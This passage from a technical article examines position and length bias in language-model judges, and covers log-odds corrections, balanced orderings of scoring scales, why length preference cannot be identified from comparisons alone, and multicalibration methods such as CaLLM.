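A single correction also fails when the judge's probability is extreme. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.99 in both orders and the estimated prior for A is 0.70. In log-odds, the correction subtracts 0.85 from 4.60, which leaves 3.75, or a probability of 0.98, so the corrected verdict is still A in both orders. Only a prior above 0.99 would change these verdicts, and a prior that high would turn almost every other verdict into B.

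Judging both orders works better here if the probabilities are available, because it measures b on the pair itself. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.99 when A labels X and 0.97 when A labels Y, half the difference in log-odds is 0.56, so the judge slightly prefers X, which a cut-off of 0.70 would not reveal.

### Variation between tasks and judges

Shi and colleagues ran the largest study of how position bias varies. Their judges compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's on MT-Bench, and answers from ten models with a human's on DevBench, a software development benchmark. The study measures each judge's lean on a scale from −1 (always toward the first position) to 1 (always toward the second), with zero for an even split. The table shows five of the judges.

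| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Lean, MT-Bench | Lean, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 83% | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 76% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57% | 66% | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 68% | 41% | −0.07 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 12% | 0.05 | 0.88 |

Llama 4 Scout has almost no lean on MT-Bench, so a prior estimated there would correct very little. On DevBench, it picks the second answer in both orders on most pairs. For Gemma 3n E4B, a prior from MT-Bench would push the DevBench verdicts in the wrong direction. Some of the change may come from the answer format, because only one of the benchmarks allowed ties. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of which one.)

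Estimating a new prior for each benchmark would solve this part of the problem, but it would not correct for variation within a benchmark, which Shi and colleagues also found. In their regressions, the judge, the type of task and the model that wrote the answers helped predict both consistency and lean, while answer length mattered very little. A typical test set contains several types of task and answers from many models, so one prior has to cover different biases.

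Shi and colleagues also found that judges are more consistent when one answer is clearly better. This sometimes helps predict which pairs will flip, but it is not evidence that b varies. Even if b is constant, a pair stops flipping once |s| exceeds |b − t|, so consistency would rise with the quality gap.

Part of the relationship also follows from how they measure the gap. The gap is the distance between a model's win rate and one half, and each flipped pair counts as half a win. A model whose pairs often flip therefore cannot have a large gap. If 60% of its pairs flip, for example, its win rate can be at most 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, which limits the gap to 0.20.

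### Variation between similar pairs

The best evidence against a single correction comes from judges that, on the same task, favor the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on news summaries. Its position term was close to zero, even though its verdict depended on the order of the answers in more than a hundred pairs.

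*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single questions. GPT-4.1-mini mostly chose the first answer on 17 of 29 questions and the second answer or a tie on the other 12, which is not significantly different from an even split. Yet when each question was tested separately, 24 of the 29 showed a significant position bias. These tests are evidence of position bias only if each answer came first equally often, because otherwise a judge that reliably picks the better answer could produce the same result.

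Randomness, which could also produce flips in both directions, explains little when a judge reliably repeats its verdicts. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 0.95 for repetition stability in Shi and colleagues' tests. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B was the most stable judge, at 0.992, but was also among the most biased toward a position.

The bias also changes with the prompt. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B as a judge of code generation, code repair and test generation, adding cues to the prompt such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think. The effect of a cue on accuracy could reverse when the correct answer moved from A to B. A cue that makes the judge choose A more often would do this, because it raises accuracy when A is correct and lowers it when B is. Testing with the correct answer in only one position would make such a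 cue seem to improve or worsen the judging itself.

### Reasoning leaves fewer but more extreme cases

Reasoning before answering removes many of a judge's flips, but not all. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), switching on a model's thinking mode raised average consistency from 83–91% to 91–94% across several tests of bias, including position. These figures exclude the test on answer length, where the judges did worse without thinking.

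The remaining flips are harder to correct because the judge tends to give almost all of the probability to one letter. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could choose among four verdicts. When it forced a judge to answer with a single letter, the other three letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30. Each therefore had a probability of at most about four in a hundred billion, which is too low for any plausible prior to change the verdict.

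The study concludes that in the ordinary prompt, where the reasoning came first, the verdict only repeats a decision already reached in the reasoning, so the verdict's probability gives little information about how close that decision was.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) supports this account. It measured how far a judgment moved when the answers were swapped. Judging without written reasoning always lowered the average squared shift, even when it raised the average shift. Squaring gives more weight to large shifts, so two shifts of 0.3 have a higher average than shifts of 0 and 0.5 but a lower average square. Without written reasoning, the judges therefore had fewer cases of the extreme position bias that a cut-off cannot fix.

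### Scoring scales with more than two options

Swapping two answers puts each one in each position once. When a judge instead scores a single answer by choosing from a list of five described levels, reversing the list does not put every level in every position. It exchanges the first level with the last but leaves the third in the middle. If the judge favours the ends of the list, the third level is at a disadvantage in both orders.

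*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* solves this by listing the scores in ten orders. Five are the rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1), and the other five are the rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each score therefore appears twice in each position, and an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserve. The table shows how often three judges picked each position on the SummEval summaries.

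| Judge | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The study also fits a statistical model with terms for the score the text deserves, the judge's overall tendency to give each score, and each place on the list. The place terms are the equivalent of a position term for several options. The effect of place was statistically significant in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

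Averaging over the ten orders brought the scores closer to human ratings mainly when the judge was strongly biased. Compared with asking ten times in the standard order, it detectably improved correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations. The largest gain was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval. Ten random orders did about as well as the ten balanced ones. Fewer than ten may be enough, since three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%. Ten repetitions of the standard order gave only 8%.

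The order of the levels had a larger effect on which answer scored highest. With four candidate answers per question, the top-scoring answer changed on 15% to 41% of questions when the study replaced the standard order with the balanced ones. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no overall position preference, it changed on 21% to 38%. The study attributes this to variation from item to item, as in the example where half the pairs have b = 1 and half have b = −1. However, some of the changes may only be broken ties, because a judge that repeats the same whole-number score will often rate two answers equally, and averaging over different orders can separate them.

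Correcting for the order of the levels does not remove the bias from the order of the criteria. When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference in a criterion's average score between positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Balancing both orders at once would take many more calls, but randomizing both for each call would approximate this with fewer calls.

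### Disagreement with people after calibration

Even if a correction removed every effect of order, the judge could still disagree with people about which answers are good. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning with Human Judgement* that this disagreement is the main problem, and that calibration cannot solve it even with human labels.

Their test uses scores instead of comparisons. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a judge gives a text a certain score is proportional to the judge's prior for that score times how well the text fits the judge's idea of that score. If the prior were the only problem, replacing it with the prior of human raters would fix the scores. Liu and colleagues estimated the judge's prior from its average probabilities and the human prior from human ratings, then multiplied each of the judge's probabilities by the human prior divided by the judge's. For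 instance, if the judge gives a 4 to 60% of texts and people give it to 30%, the probability of a 4 is halved before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

Correcting the prior lowered the average error in coherence scores from 1.62 to 1.16 points on HANNA, a collection of short stories, but raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. Liu and colleagues reason that the correction would have fixed a wrong prior, so they conclude that the judges have different standards from people.

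The error on HANNA fell by 28%, so the prior was a substantial part of the problem there. The test doesn't show that the remaining errors come from the judge having a different idea of coherence, because they could also come from overconfidence. If a judge gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.99 and a score of 3 only 0.01, tripling the weight of the 3 still leaves the 4 far ahead, as in the 0.99 example above.

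Comparing two texts doesn't require estimating a human prior, because each label should win half the time if the order is random. Liu and colleagues ranked texts through such comparisons, with and without averaging the two orders. Averaging raised the rank correlation between Mistral 7B's coherence rankings and human ratings on SummEval from 0.256 to 0.329. For GPT-3.5 the gain was smaller, from 0.368 to 0.385, which they attribute to its heavily skewed probabilities. Across three judges and three datasets, the highest correlation after averaging was 0.577. Human ratings are noisy, so no judge could reach 1, but the order of the texts clearly did not cause most of the disagreement.

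Zhou, Wan and colleagues, a team that includes five of the same researchers, give a partial reply in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*. They found that changing only the wording of the instructions can badly skew a judge's preferences, and that prompts with fairer preferences lead to better agreement with people. So reducing a skew can help. But a new prompt can change s as well as b, so the two results are compatible if the better prompts also improve the judge's preferences. Liu, Yang and colleagues also go beyond the prior in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, aligning a judge with human preferences in several stages without training its weights.

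### Why comparisons cannot separate length from quality

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a judge's preference for long answers or for formatting. Xu and colleagues prove that adding a length term to the Bradley–Terry model, as DIAL does for position, cannot estimate the length preference from the verdicts, however many comparisons the judge makes.

Let u be the quality of an answer, x its length (or any other fixed feature), and c the judge's preference for that feature. The log-odds that answer 1 wins when it comes first are u₁ − u₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + b. Now choose any number d, add d·x to the quality of every answer and subtract d from c:

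(u₁ + d·x₁) − (u₂ + d·x₂) + (c − d)(x₁ − x₂) + b

= u₁ − u₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + b

Every predicted verdict is the same whatever the value of c, so we cannot use the verdicts to determine which value is right. Suppose X is long, Y is short, and the judge prefers X by 1. X may be better by 1, and the judge may have no length bias. It is also possible that the answers are equally good and the judge favors longer answers by 1, or that Y is better by 1 and the judge favors longer answers by 2.

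The position term does not have this problem because the tester can move an answer without changing its quality or length. Position is therefore one of the few biases that a tester can measure from verdicts alone.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of adding the length term anyway. They combined true and false statements into sets of 30 answers to factual questions, with exactly five fully correct answers in each set. They also gave some answers elaborate phrasing that added no information, independently of how correct the answers were. The table shows the share of the five fully correct answers that each of the 15 judges placed in its top five.

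| Judge | Without a length term | With a length term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

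The length term helps the cheaper judges a lot, which seems to contradict the proof. The explanation is that the fitting procedure has to choose among all the equally good values of c, and it does so by assuming that quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues had made that true when they built the answers. (Most judges saw only one to five sets, and among the cheaper judges only the gains for Llama and Qwen, with ten sets each, are statistically significant.)

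Correcting for length assumes that length is unrelated to quality. When that assumption is false, the correction removes real differences in quality. People's ratings of the SummEval summaries rise with length, and there the length term lowered the share from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between quality and length exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Taking the majority verdict over both orders left the share at 0.61 for the cheaper judges, because their errors came from the phrasing and not from the order.

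### Two ways to supply the missing information

Xu and colleagues suggest checking the correction against a few trusted verdicts, from people or from a much stronger judge. The tester fits the model with and without the length term, and uses the term only if the model with it agrees with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the model without it. In 6,000 simulated decisions for each number of trusted verdicts, the check wrongly switched the correction on twice with five verdicts and never with ten or more. However, the test covered only 60 sets of answers, so the true error rate with ten or more could be as high as 6%.

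The check is too cautious. With 40 trusted verdicts, it switched the correction on in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant to quality. The top-five share in those cases was 0.76, compared with 0.85 when the correction was always on. Forty verdicts from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own evaluation of the set, so the check makes most sense for a judge used repeatedly on similar material.

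Their other remedy is to write the same content in a short and a long version. The two versions are assumed to have the same quality, so a comparison between them has log-odds of c + b when the long one comes first, and judging them in both orders isolates c. More data helps in this design. To see how tightly the verdicts constrain c, Xu and colleagues measured how much the fit worsened as c moved away from its best value. With 40 pairs of versions, it worsened by 172.7 units of log-likelihood. In the ordinary design, it did not worsen at all for any set they tried, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

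This works only if the longer version is no better. Xu and colleagues could ensure that by adding phrases without content. A longer answer from a real chatbot usually contains extra explanations or examples, and a rewriter who cuts them may make the answer worse. The estimate of c would then include a real difference in quality. The design therefore works well for measuring how a judge responds to empty phrasing, but not for determining how much credit a useful explanation deserves.

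### Corrections that differ between groups

If b is 1 on coding questions and −1 on writing questions, a tester can remove both biases by estimating a separate prior for each type of question. The single correction failed only because it treated both types alike. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* generalises this approach with multicalibration, which requires a judge's probabilities to match the observed frequencies within many groups at once.

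Suppose a judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.80 on both coding and writing questions, but people choose that answer on 60% of the coding pairs and 90% of the writing pairs. If the two kinds are equally common, a single correction curve would replace 0.80 with 0.75 for both, while multicalibration would use 0.60 for coding and 0.90 for writing. Multicalibration starts with the judge's probabilities, finds a group where they differ from people's choices, adjusts them for that group, and repeats until no group has a large error.

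An algorithm searches for groups with errors, using the judge's confidence and the difference between the answers' embeddings, so the tester does not have to name the groups. Compared with the uncorrected judge, the method typically reduced error by 64% for position, 60% for answer length and 46% for a judge's preference for its own model family. The best reductions from the other methods tested, including PORTIA, CalibraEval and averaging both orders, were 36%, 22% and 31%. On the largest dataset, the method's length-related error was 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for averaging both orders, the next best method.

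Giving the algorithm the groups as well (the order of the answers, which answer was longer and which models wrote them) reduced the errors further. The error related to position fell from 3.7% to 2.5% on Chatbot Arena and from 6.9% to 4.7% on RewardBench, and the error related to length fell by about half on the largest dataset.

This flexibility requires much more information than PriDe needs. CaLLM needs a confidence score from the judge, an embedding of every answer, and pairs with human verdicts, preferably tens of thousands. Its guarantee covers a group that the tester does not name only if the embeddings capture the group itself or the pattern of the judge's errors, and the guarantee weakens for rare groups. If the pairs with b = 1 and b = −1 look alike in the embeddings, CaLLM cannot separate them any better than a single prior can.

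Verdicts can still flip even when the error in these tests is low. The study measures whether probabilities match people's choices on average within a group, which it explicitly distinguishes from consistency after a swap. On pairs where the judge's letter depends entirely on the order of the answers, CaLLM could reach a low error by giving both answers a probability near one half. The tester would then rightly distrust the verdict, but still not know which answer is better.

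The human verdicts give CaLLM evidence about whether a long answer deserved to win, which comparisons by the judge alone cannot provide. But if the people who gave those verdicts chose longer answers because those answers looked more thorough, the corrected judge will learn to do the same.
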